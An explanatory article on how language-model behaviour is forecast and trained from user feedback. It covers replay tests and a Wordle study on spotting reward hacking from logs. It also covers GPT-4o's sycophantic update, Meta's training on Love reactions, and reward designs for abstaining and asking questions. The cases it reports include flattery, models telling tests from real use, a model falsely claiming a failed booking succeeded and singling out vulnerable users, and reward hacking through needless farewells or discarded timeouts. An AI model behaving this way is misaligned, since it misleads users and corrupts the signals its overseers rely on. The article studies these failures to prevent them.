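The first ratio measures the effect of different conversations. The second measures differences between the replay system and the real product, since both rates come from the same model on its own traffic. The replay system caused most of the largest errors. Without that problem, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main fault was that their pipeline for generating responses differed from the one in production, and say they have since fixed this. Any team that uses replay can run the same check by replaying its current model on that model's own recent traffic. If the replayed rates don't match the live ones, the team should fix the replay system before trusting a forecast.

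The simulation forecasts were better than one simpler method and about as good as another. In 13 cases, the rate of disallowed content such as hate or harassment changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. But assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 worked about as well overall as simulation, which was better in 11 of 20 categories and had no better an average score. Simulation was better in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but nobody knows before a release which categories those will be. Williams and colleagues also revised their forecasts after GPT-5.4's release, though before they looked at its production data.

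The rate of a behaviour in live traffic can vary even when the model stays the same. In the typical category, the rate varied more within a single deployment than it changed from one deployment to the next. Updates to the system prompt may explain some of the variation within a deployment. For the largest changes, the difference between deployments was greater than the variation within one. Even so, a new rate after a release is weak evidence that the new weights caused the change, unless engineers have compared both models on the same requests.

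Replay has an advantage over artificial tests, which a model may recognise. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, it labelled 5.4 percent of real conversations as tests, along with 5.1 percent of replayed ones and about 99 to 100 percent of those from traditional evaluations.

The method can miss rare behaviour. OpenAI says its experiments could not be expected to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A behaviour that occurs at that rate would appear once on average in a sample of 200,000 messages, and 37 percent of such samples would not contain it. Edits and questions are common enough that this limit does not affect them.

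Coding agents present a different problem because their responses depend on files, commands and network services that may have changed since the original session. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to predict. In an experiment with about 120,000 internal Codex sessions, Williams and colleagues used another language model to imitate the tools' responses. They gave it the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to some services. A third model then tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Without the extra material, the figure was 11.6 percent.

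The standard method generates only one response per conversation, so for an agent like Composer it could show that a new checkpoint asks more questions, but not whether users get a better edit after answering them. Measuring that requires a randomised test with real users.

### Trying to recognise reward hacking from old logs

Sometimes a team has only records of what the old policy did, without a replay or a live test. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, a small study from 2026, examines whether such records can show that a new policy is hacking its reward rather than merely behaving differently. In Wordle, the player guesses a hidden word, and coloured tiles mark correct letters. The experiment used a small language model, 156 possible words and a flawed reward that valued a correct letter in the wrong place more than one in the right place. The true score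 rewarded solving the game quickly.

The author recorded 2,000 games by the old policy, which chose a random word 15 percent of the time so that every word had some chance of appearing. Each game then received a weight according to how much more likely the new policy was to play it:

$$w = \prod_t \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Each recorded game is weighted by the product, over its guesses, of the new policy's probability of making that guess divided by the old policy's. If the two policies are similar, most games have comparable weights, and a weighted average of the recorded rewards estimates how the new policy would score. If they differ a lot, a few games carry nearly all the weight and the estimate becomes unreliable. The *effective sample size* measures this as the share of recorded games that effectively contribute to the estimate. Another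 measurement was how often the new policy chose words that the old one almost never chose except at random.

| New policy | True score | Effective sample size | Choices the old policy almost never made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless drift | About the same | 0.64 | 5% |
| Real improvement | Higher | 0.03 | 1% |
| General deterioration | Lower | 0.12 | 12% |
| Suspected hacker, later cleared | About the same | 0.00 | 12% |
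| Three confirmed hackers | Lower | 0.00 | 15–16% |

A low effective sample size could not identify hacking, because the real improvement also fell below the study's reliability threshold of 0.05. The share of unfamiliar choices looks more promising because it was highest for the three hacking policies, but the author treats it only as a candidate signal. The case for it is weaker still because the policy that was suspected and then cleared had as high a share as the policy that had deteriorated, even though the cleared policy's true score had not measurably changed.

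A fairer test compared one reward-hacking policy with a harmless policy whose weights varied by a similar amount. A measure counted as specific to hacking if it separated the two policies and tracked the gap between the flawed reward and the true score more closely than it tracked the distance from the old policy, but none of the six measures did both.

The case of the suspected policy also shows why both policies should be given the same requests. A programming error had initially given the policies different hidden words, and the suspected policy's true score appeared to have fallen by 0.051, enough to label it as reward hacking. Repeating the training and using the same words for every policy gave differences of −0.002 and +0.002.

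This study used one seed, one small model and one flawed reward, so its numbers may not carry over to other systems. The reward-hacking models were also artificial, because seven attempts to produce lasting hacking through reinforcement learning failed and the author instead trained the model to imitate a program that exploited the reward. One of these models still shows how a simple success rate can mislead. It solved 64.5 percent of its games, up from 53 percent for the model it was trained from, but its true score fell from 0.245 to 0.207. The author could tell from the logs that it behaved differently, but had to run new games and measure its true score directly to establish that the change was harmful.

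## When user feedback improves and behaviour gets worse

In the Wordle experiment, one policy solved more games while its true score fell. Something similar can happen when the score comes from users, whose ratings of a model can rise while the model serves them less well. The argument for expecting this has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Users reward what pleases them at once.
2. Training makes rewarded behaviour more common, along with whatever tends to accompany it.
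3. A measure used as the reward therefore loses value as a check on the result.

The argument matters only where what pleases users differs from what helps them. Often the two are the same, since a programmer whose code fails to run is neither pleased nor helped. They differed very publicly in ChatGPT in the spring of 2025.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them when it should not have. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

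OpenAI trains such updates on a weighted combination of reward signals. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It calls this an "early assessment" and does not report a training run that differed only in the thumbs signal. In a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that teams inside the company similarly found that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

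Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the effects of separate changes can add up. Suppose, for illustration, that the primary reward scores a flattering answer 0.30 lower than a frank one. If a thumbs signal favours the flattering answer by 0.20 and a second change favours it by 0.15, either one alone leaves the frank answer ahead. Together they favour the flattering answer by 0.35, which puts it 0.05 ahead, and training starts to make flattery more common.

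Pre-release tests did not stop the update. Offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. Users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model, but OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Thumbs ratings were now part of the reward, and the other two measures could also favour an agreeable model.

Some expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI released the model anyway because of positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when A/B results look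 good.

The release and its reversal took less than a week:

- **Thursday 24 April:** OpenAI starts the rollout, and completes it the next day.
- **Sunday 27 April:** After two days of monitoring, OpenAI concludes that the model's behaviour is not acceptable. Late that night it changes the system prompt to limit the harm.
- **Monday 28 April:** OpenAI begins a full return to the previous version, which takes about 24 hours.

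The previous version, which OpenAI released in late March, had a milder form of the same fault. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the "last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. Comparing the April model only with its predecessor would therefore have understated how far ChatGPT had drifted. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to revert to an older version because it would lose the March version's gains in maths, science and coding.

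In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help only if OpenAI measured satisfaction correctly. Four employees told the New York Times that users in the A/B test were also more likely to return to the April model each day, so a reward based on daily return would have favoured it too.

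### What users reward

Controlled experiments support the first premise, at least for personal advice. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either affirmed what they had done or did not. People with the affirming chatbot rated the quality of its responses 9 percent higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They also rated themselves 25 percent more in the right and were 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship.

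Nobody could establish who had been at fault in those real conflicts. In a second experiment, 804 people read dilemmas in which an online community had judged the person asking for advice to be in the wrong. Participants again rated affirming responses 9 percent higher for quality, but those responses reduced willingness to make amends by 28 percent.

Ratings from a real product show a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched over 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for example by confirming a user's story of being persecuted or writing messages for the user to send to a partner. Conversations where this risk was moderate or severe received a thumbs-up more often than average. This held across subject areas, but the data cannot show how the same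 users would have rated a more careful answer.

Users might change their minds about a sycophantic chatbot once the novelty wears off, and two longer trials had different results on this. In one, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 1,364 participants either discussed personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot for three weeks or, as a control, used no chatbot. Users of the sycophantic chatbot consistently found it more helpful and more understanding, and felt increasingly understood as the weeks passed. But they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though this difference is small and comes from an exploratory measure. In a separate test, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels,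 and 54.6 percent most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, assigned 2,028 British adults to models that either sought a personal relationship, by being warm and claiming to have feelings, or avoided one. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, four weeks later, the gap had narrowed to 4 points. The relationship-seeking models had no discernible effect on emotional or social health, but they left people sadder when conversations ended and keener to seek AI companionship in future.

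A reward based on later ratings would have partly corrected for the early enthusiasm in that trial. A reward based on whether people came back might not have, because people came to want AI company more while enjoying it less. In both trials, however, the researchers fixed the chatbots' behaviour in advance instead of training a model on participants' ratings, so they did not test the long-term effects of a full training loop.

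### What training does with those ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues ran such a loop with simulated users. They repeatedly collected thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on the latest version of a small Llama model and used those ratings to train the next version. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a trip but the booking tool failed. The user could not see the failure and tended to give a bad rating if the assistant mentioned it. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to cast doubt on whether the user should travel.

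In another setting, only 2 percent of users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour such as drug use. The model learned to recognise these users from details about their background and behaved properly with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no substantial deterioration. The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment supports the second premise but doesn't show how often real users do this.

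Feedback from people does not always push a model towards flattery. Sharma and colleagues also tested a *preference model*, which predicts which responses people would prefer, on 360 prompts designed to tempt an assistant into undermining users' judgement. They generated 32 responses to each prompt and selected the one that the preference model scored highest. This barely changed the rate of harmful responses, even though users tend to give such conversations higher thumbs ratings. Anthropic had trained the preference model to favour honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may have offset the bias in users' ratings. This fits OpenAI's account, in which another reward signal had limited sycophancy.

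Sycophancy also has other sources. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three families of open models at each stage of training. Most of the sycophancy was already present before preference training, the stage in which models learn from pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Preference training increased sycophancy in only 4 of 9 comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. In one model, OLMo 3, agreement with users' opinions rose by 2.2 points during preference training, then by 11.7 points during later training that included rewards for verifiably correct answers.

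Those models learned from fixed datasets, so the study does not rule out the live thumbs signal as a cause of GPT-4o's sycophancy. It suggests that engineers should measure a reward's bias before blaming user feedback for a sycophantic model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) offers such a measure, called reward tilt, and finds that it predicts which way behaviour drifts. A team could do a simple check of this kind by comparing the reward's scores for agreeable but wrong answers with its scores for correct answers to the same questions.

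### Meta's experiment with Love reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports what happened when Meta added users' reactions to the reward for its deployed chatbot, Meta AI. Users can press on a response to add a heart, called a Love reaction, but only about 0.1 percent of messages receive one. The researchers chose hearts partly because they correlated with continued use. When the share of hearts in a user's first-day feedback was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8 percent higher. This does not show that hearts cause people to stay, since people who already like the product may be more likely both to give hearts and to keep using it.

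The researchers trained a reward model to estimate the chance that a response would receive a heart. They then trained three versions of a chatbot with the same reward weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) but different weights for the predicted chance of a heart. They A/B tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
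| Weight on Love | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Live Love reactions, against baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in offline tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts are rare, so a 28 percent gain means 128 per 100,000 messages instead of 100. The 9.7 percent gain has a margin of error from about 0.7 to 18.7 percent, calculated as if every prompt were independent. If repeated reactions from the same users raised the variance by a fifth, the 9.7 percent gain would no longer be statistically significant, though the 28 percent gain would remain significant even if the variance tripled.

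The helpfulness score comes from a model trained on expert annotators' choices between pairs of responses. In models of this type, a difference in scores corresponds to a probability of being preferred. If Meta did not rescale the scores, the gap of 0.25 between the baseline and the aggressive version gives

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.25}} \approx 0.56$$

so annotators would choose the baseline's response about 56 percent of the time. For the moderate version the figure is 52 percent. The loss is modest, but it grew as hearts became more common.

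Users often give a heart to close a conversation, and a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The aggressive version began to say goodbye when users weren't ending the conversation. In one case, it repeated its farewell each time the user typed gibberish. The moderate version's use of "bye" nearly tripled, although Han and colleagues saw no such repetition and classed it as free of visible reward hacking. Both versions trained for hearts ended about half as many responses with a follow-up question as the baseline did.

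The extra goodbyes explain little of the 28 percent gain in hearts. Even if they stayed twice as likely to earn a heart, they would account for only about 2 points of it. Most of the rest probably came from a change in tone, since the responses became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while their average length changed by no more than 2 percent. Filtering out needless goodbyes would therefore remove the obvious symptom but leave most of the shift in behaviour.

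According to the paper's appendix, among the ten most common types of conversation, hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat or companionship. Cheng and colleagues' experiments give particular reason to distrust ratings of relationship advice. The published results for the three versions do not include retention, so they cannot show whether users who gave more hearts also stayed longer.

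### What the 0.95 correlation can show

Before training the three versions, Han and colleagues checked whether the reward model could predict live reactions. They took ten versions of Meta's chat model, none directly optimised for hearts, and compared each one's average predicted score on 10,000 fixed prompts with the change in hearts during a live A/B test. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten models, the approximate 95 percent interval is 0.80 to 0.99, but even the low end is a strong correlation.

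The researchers suggest using the score to decide which models to release, together with separate checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety. But a correlation measured on models that were not trained to raise the score may not hold for models that were. Suppose the score is the sum of a response's usefulness and its friendliness, and the ten models are all about equally friendly. Differences in the score then come almost entirely from usefulness, so the score appears to measure usefulness very well. Training on the score could then raise friendliness by three points and lower usefulness by one, which would raise the score by two. Data from the ten earlier models would not reveal this risk, because none of them was trained to raise the score.

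According to Meta's figures, the average predicted chance of a heart rose by 18 percent from the baseline to the moderate version and by 33 percent from the baseline to the aggressive version. The live gains were 9.7 and 28 percent, and both predictions fall within the margins of error. The reward model therefore still predicted hearts reasonably well, but the link between hearts and helpfulness weakened. A more accurate reward model would not fix this, because users do give hearts to farewells.

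After Meta trained the chatbot on Love reactions, the live Love rate still measured those reactions, but Meta could not take an increase as evidence that the chatbot had become more helpful. The helpfulness score was also part of the reward, with a much larger weight, yet it still exposed the trade-off. A signal used in the reward can therefore remain useful as a check, but signals kept out of the reward altogether would be a stronger one.

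### When real users catch the fault

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with in front of real users, and that each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report". The GPT-4o episode partly supports this, since offline evaluations had looked good but users objected within days of the release. However, real users had also preferred the model in the A/B test. That test measured quick ratings and return visits, whereas people complained after the release in their own words. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a user who jokingly proposed opening a cafe that served soggy cereal. The model answered that the idea "has potential". An exchange like that shows the fault much more clearly than a thumbs-down would.

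Cursor's claim holds best when users notice a failure soon and can report it, as with code that crashes. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour, which is long enough for many errors to appear. The report also has to affect the reward or reach an engineer. Users could see that Composer asked needless questions, but the reward did not penalise it for asking them.

User feedback can miss failures that are pleasant, delayed or invisible to the user. Flattery is pleasant, so users may reward it. A security flaw may not cause trouble until months after the user accepted the code, long after a live training loop has counted that acceptance as a success. In the simulated booking experiment, the user could not see that the tool had failed, and a false confirmation earned a better rating than an honest report of the failure. Most users also have nothing to report when a model misbehaves with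 only 2 percent of them.

Sharma and colleagues' data allow a rough comparison of noticed and unnoticed harm. In some conversations, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs with Claude's encouragement, and most showed no regret. Users rated these conversations positively more often than average. In others, users had acted on Claude's suggestions, for example by sending a message it had drafted, and often said they regretted it. Positive ratings for these conversations were well below average. Training on these ratings would discourage suggestions that users come to regret, but would encourage Claude to reinforce false beliefs.

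Asking users how helpful a model is, rather than how engaging, may work better, but the evidence is mixed. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people found the relationship-seeking models more engaging but no more helpful, which suggests that charm has less effect on ratings of helpfulness. However, Ibrahim and colleagues found that sycophancy raised ratings of helpfulness too.

Users who notice a problem may stop giving feedback. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who recognised sycophancy, stopped conversing with the chatbot and used it only for practical tasks. Suppose 70 of 100 users approve of a chatbot's conversation and 30 do not. If 20 of those 30 stop chatting, approval among the remaining users rises from 70 to 87.5 percent, even though the model has not changed. A team that trains on ratings therefore also needs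 to track how many people have stopped giving them.

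## Rewards that count every outcome, including doing nothing

When dissatisfied users stop rating a chatbot, their opinions disappear from its training data. Composer's reward had similar gaps, because Cursor discarded invalid tool calls and the reward did not count edits that the agent avoided. Reward designers can close such gaps so that an agent cannot escape a bad score by leaving a task undone.

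### A score for every ending

The first step is to list every way a task can end and score each one. The illustrative scores below extend Jain's simplified reward for Cursor Tab to a coding agent asked to make an edit.

| How the task ends | Score |
|---|---|
| The user keeps the edit | 0.75 |
| The user rejects the edit | −0.25 |
| The agent declines and explains why | 0 |
| The agent asks a question and the user replies | −0.10, plus the score of whatever follows |
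| The agent asks a question and the user never replies | −0.10 |
| The agent makes an invalid tool call or runs out of time | −0.25 |
| The user stops the agent midway | −0.25 |
| A network outage ends the session | Left out of training |

An attempt with a chance $p$ of success is worth $p - 0.25$ on average. That is never worse than the score for a timeout or a broken call, so the agent gains nothing by causing either. If the chance is below 25 percent, declining openly scores highest, and it tells the user that the work hasn't been done. Requests for an explanation need separate scores, because making an edit in response to one would be a mistake.

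Discarding an outcome has the same effect on training as giving it the average score, as with Composer's invalid calls. It also distorts the figures that engineers see. Suppose an agent attempts 100 hard tasks and then learns to run out of time on half of those it would have failed:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 20 | 20 |
| Failures | 50 | 25 |
| Timeouts | 30 | 55 |
| Average score, timeouts discarded | 0.04 | 0.19 |
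| Average score, timeouts at −0.25 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

If the training system discards timeouts, the average score rises more than fivefold, although users get exactly as many successful edits as before.

Engineers can safely discard an example only if the policy's behaviour can't affect whether it is discarded. Examples lost to a regional network outage meet this condition. Those lost to a tool timeout may not, since the policy could have started a command that never finishes. Engineers can check for this by tracking the share of examples discarded at each checkpoint, split by type of request. If the share rises on hard requests, the policy may be learning to get its failures discarded.

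In a five-hour training cycle, some tasks will still be running when the system collects its data. If engineers discard them, they lose mostly long tasks, and slow failures receive no penalty. They can instead carry these tasks over to the next cycle and score them at a fixed deadline, though the data will then be slightly less on-policy.

*One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), a benchmark for clarifying questions, first scores a conversation on whether the assistant identified what the user wanted. It then subtracts points for the tokens the assistant used and for events such as refusals and redundant questions. It also penalises an assistant that never commits to an answer, and forces one at the turn limit.

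### When to abstain

How high the score for doing nothing should be is an old problem in pattern recognition. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for a system that may reject an input instead of classifying it. In the cost-based version that *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* sets out, the system should abstain when the expected cost of answering exceeds the cost of rejecting. If an error costs 1, a correct answer costs nothing and a rejection costs $d$, a system with a chance $p$ of being right should abstain when

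$$1 - p > d$$

At $d = 0.3$, for example, the system should answer only when it is at least 70 percent likely to be right.

Jain's reward for Tab is the same rule in another form. Subtracting each reward from 0.75, the best possible score, gives a cost of 0 for an accepted suggestion, 0.75 for showing nothing and 1 for a rejected suggestion. The cost of showing nothing is $d = 0.75$, so Tab should abstain when the chance of acceptance is below 25 percent.

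Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose a version for testing language models. The instructions state a confidence threshold $t$ and tell the model to answer only if its confidence is higher. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error loses $t/(1-t)$. The expected score for answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

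which is positive exactly when $p$ exceeds $t$. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. For 0.75 the formula gives 3, though the paper prints 2, which would put the threshold at two thirds.

At $t = 0.25$ the penalty is one third. Multiplying Tab's rewards by 4/3 gives the same scores: 1 for an accepted suggestion, −1/3 for a rejected one and 0 for silence. Any other term in the reward must be multiplied by the same factor, so a 0.10 penalty for asking a question becomes 0.133.

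Kalai and colleagues were concerned about models that guess too much. In nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance both score zero. This amounts to a threshold of zero, so guessing always has at least as high an expected score as abstaining. Composer had the opposite fault for a similar reason. In both cases, the score for abstaining did not reflect how abstaining affects the user.

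Kalai and colleagues point out that one model may be the best at every threshold if the instructions state the threshold, whereas a hidden threshold forces a trade-off between accuracy and coverage. They propose stating the threshold in evaluations, but a team could also try it in training by varying $t$ from task to task and rewarding the model accordingly. If the model learned to follow the stated threshold, engineers could later make it more or less cautious by changing a number in the prompt.

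The rule needs a good estimate of $p$. A separate filter that overestimates $p$ by 15 percentage points will let through suggestions whose true chance of success is only 10 percent. Reinforcement learning on real outcomes can correct this error, because those suggestions lose reward on average.

### Crediting a question with the edit that follows

A clarifying question is a form of abstention, but it can lead to a better edit later. Giving every question a score of zero ignores this. The repair is to credit the question with the value of the edit that follows, minus a cost for interrupting the user. If the agent's chance of success is $p$ now and would be $p'$ after an answer, and an interruption costs $k$, then

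$$\text{edit now} = p - 0.25 \qquad\qquad \text{ask first} = p' - 0.25 - k$$

Asking is better than editing when $p' - p$ is greater than $k$. With $k = 0.10$, three requests might look like this:

| Chance now | Chance after an answer | Edit now | Ask first | Decline | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.15 | **0.45** | 0 | Ask |
| 0.80 | 0.85 | **0.55** | 0.50 | 0 | Edit |
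| 0.05 | 0.20 | −0.20 | −0.15 | **0** | Decline |

The agent should now ask about the first request, because the answer doubles the chance of success and is well worth an interruption. On the second, the answer raises that chance by only five points, so the agent should edit without asking. A flat score of zero for questions would have led the agent to edit in both cases, losing 0.30 on the first. A reward that punished bad edits without crediting good ones would have led it to ask in both.

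The agent loses 0.10 reward for each question in a chain that never leads to an edit, so putting off the work indefinitely keeps reducing its reward.

A question can also be worthwhile because it prevents a pointless edit. Suppose the agent's 40 percent chance of success reflects two equally likely possibilities. If the project supports the requested change, the edit has an 80 percent chance of success; if it doesn't, the edit will fail. Editing now has an expected reward of 0.15. If the agent asks first, it can edit in the first case, for an expected reward of 0.55, and decline in the second, for 0. The average is 0.275, or 0.175 after subtracting 0.1 for the interruption. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply this reasoning to language-model agents in general, weighing the expected gain from a question against the mental effort it requires of the user.

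The training system observes only whether the user kept or rejected the later edit, not $p'$, and it has to pass that result back to the earlier question. A question before an accepted edit scores 0.65, and one before a rejected edit scores −0.35. When 80 percent of the later edits succeed, the average is 0.45, as in the table. Passing the result back requires logs that join the question, the reply and the edit into one record. If the system scores each response separately, the question receives only its penalty, and training will suppress even useful questions.

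The reward also has to measure any edit made after a question against the original request. Otherwise the agent can use questions to shrink the task, for example by asking whether it may just rename a variable for now. If the smaller edit has a 95 percent chance of acceptance, asking appears to have an expected reward of 0.60. But if that edit does only a fifth of the requested work, its expected reward before subtracting the interruption penalty is 0.14 rather than 0.70, which leaves 0.04 for asking. The agent should then attempt the full edit if its expected reward is 0.15.

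### Estimating the cost of an interruption

On this scale, an accepted edit is worth one point more than a rejected one. A penalty of 0.10 per question therefore means that a user would accept a question only if it raised the chance of success by at least ten percentage points. An A/B test can help check this figure. Suppose one version succeeds on 62 percent of tasks with 0.5 questions per task, and another succeeds on 60 percent with 0.3. The first gains 0.02 in success for 0.2 extra questions, so the two are equally good if the penalty is exactly 0.10. Users who mind interruptions more than that are better off with the second version.

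Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, call such a figure the break-even valuation. They also let the cost vary with the question:

$$\text{cost} = 1 + \left(1 - \frac{r}{20}\right) + \left(1 - \frac{v}{10}\right)$$

Here $r$ rates how easy the message is to read, up to 20, and $v$ rates the question's value, up to 10. A language model gives both ratings without seeing the user's reply. Value is high only if the task needs the answer, the user can supply it, and the agent can't find it in the conversation or with its tools. A clear, necessary question with $r = 18$ and $v = 9$ has a penalty of 1.2 units. A wordy question about something the agent could have looked up, with $r = 12$ and $v = 2$, has a penalty of 2.2 units. If designers subtract 0.08 from the reward per unit, the first question lowers the reward by about 0.10 and the second by about 0.18.

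Human annotators compared pairs of conversations that contained the same number of questions and judged which had taken more effort. When they expressed a preference, it matched this measure 75 percent of the time. That is good enough to be useful, but Zhang and colleagues used the measure to evaluate agents, not to train them. If the rating model were used in a reward, it would become another proxy, and a policy might learn to phrase unnecessary questions so that they look necessary.

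Their results also suggest that many questions add little. Across eight models and four kinds of customer service, limiting agents to one to three questions cut the burden on users by 36 to 73 percent, while the agents kept 86 to 94 percent of their task reward. How often a model asked did not predict how much it gained from asking. GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6 gained more than twice as much per unit of user burden as any other model. A question rate that suits one checkpoint may therefore be wrong for the next if the model's questions have become more useful.

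Asking a question also delays the task. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several agents that share one busy person, with separate penalties for notifying the person, for the time taken to answer, and for each period that a task remains incomplete. If the person is available in any given period with probability $a$, a question waits $1/a$ periods on average. Suppose the penalties are 0.03 for notification, 0.04 for answering and 0.01 for each period of delay. The total is 0.10 if the person is available one period in three, and 0.17 if it is one in ten. A question that raises the chance of success by 15 percentage points is worth asking in the first case but not in the second.

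An agent with other work to do can avoid some of this delay. In Wang and colleagues' model, the agent can continue with parts of the task that don't depend on the answer, so it may do better to ask early and work while it waits. It can also search for the answer itself and withdraw the question if it succeeds. A coding agent, for example, might find the intended behaviour in the project's tests. Each failed search makes it less likely that the answer exists. If there is a 60 percent chance that the answer exists, and each search finds an existing answer half the time, the first search has a 30 percent chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 21 percent chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 14 percent chance.

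### When users never reply

Some users will close the session without answering. If the training system discards those cases, it makes the same mistake as it did with the invalid tool calls. In the example where an answer raises the chance of success from 0.40 to 0.80, suppose only 30 percent of users reply. The recorded questions have an average reward of 0.45, because they include only the users who replied. The average over all users is $0.3 \times 0.55 - 0.10 = 0.065$, which is less than the 0.15 for editing at once.

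With a reply rate of $\rho$, and a score of −0.10 for an unanswered question, asking is worth $0.55\rho - 0.10$. It beats editing only if more than about 45 percent of users reply. The agent can lower this requirement by making its best guess after a set time. Asking is then worth

$$0.55\rho + 0.15(1-\rho) - 0.10$$

and is better than editing at once if more than 25 percent reply. This option suits reversible edits best, since a user may return to find work based on a wrong guess.

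A user who doesn't answer a question may have solved the problem with its help, or may reply the next day. A fixed deadline will wrongly count some of these cases as failures, but it applies equally to every checkpoint. Engineers can check whether the deadline is reasonable by tracking a sample of unanswered questions past it.

### Adding rewards without changing the best policy

A small bonus for every edit, added to reverse a fall in the edit rate, also changes which edits are worth making. With a bonus of 0.05, the expected reward for an edit is $p - 0.20$, so the threshold falls from 25 to 20 percent. The agent can also earn more by splitting one edit into several, or by making a change and then undoing it. Doing this ten times earns 1.0 in bonuses, more than the 0.75 for an edit that the user keeps. In an early example of this fault, an agent learning to ride a bicycle received a reward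 for progress towards its goal and learned to ride in circles.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of extra reward that avoids the problem, called *potential-based shaping*. Designers choose a potential $\Phi$, a number that says how promising each situation is. When an action moves the agent from situation $s$ to situation $s'$, it receives the extra reward

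$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. Adding up the discounted extra rewards over a task of $T$ steps gives

$$\sum_{i=0}^{T-1} \gamma^i \left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{i+1}) - \Phi(s_i)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If every ending has a potential of zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. This depends on where the task started and on nothing the agent did.

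For a coding agent, the potential could be the share of the project's tests that pass. Suppose $\gamma = 1$ and 20 percent of the tests pass at the start. If the agent raises the share to 50 percent and then to 90 percent, it gets extra rewards of 0.3 and 0.4, then −0.9 when the task ends. If it goes through 30 percent instead of 50, the extra rewards are 0.1, 0.6 and −0.9. Both add up to −0.2. Making a change and undoing it adds nothing to the total, since the agent returns to the same potential.

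Potential-based shaping also depends on recording the last step of every session, however it ends. If a session ends abruptly and the training system does not record the final −0.9, the agent keeps 0.7 that it should have lost. It can then gain reward by reaching a promising state and stopping there, perhaps by asking a question that the user never answers.

Ng and colleagues proved that shaping of this form preserves the optimal policy, and that any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy look best unless designers know more about the environment. They note that multiplying all rewards by a positive number is also harmless, as in the rescaling of Tab's reward.

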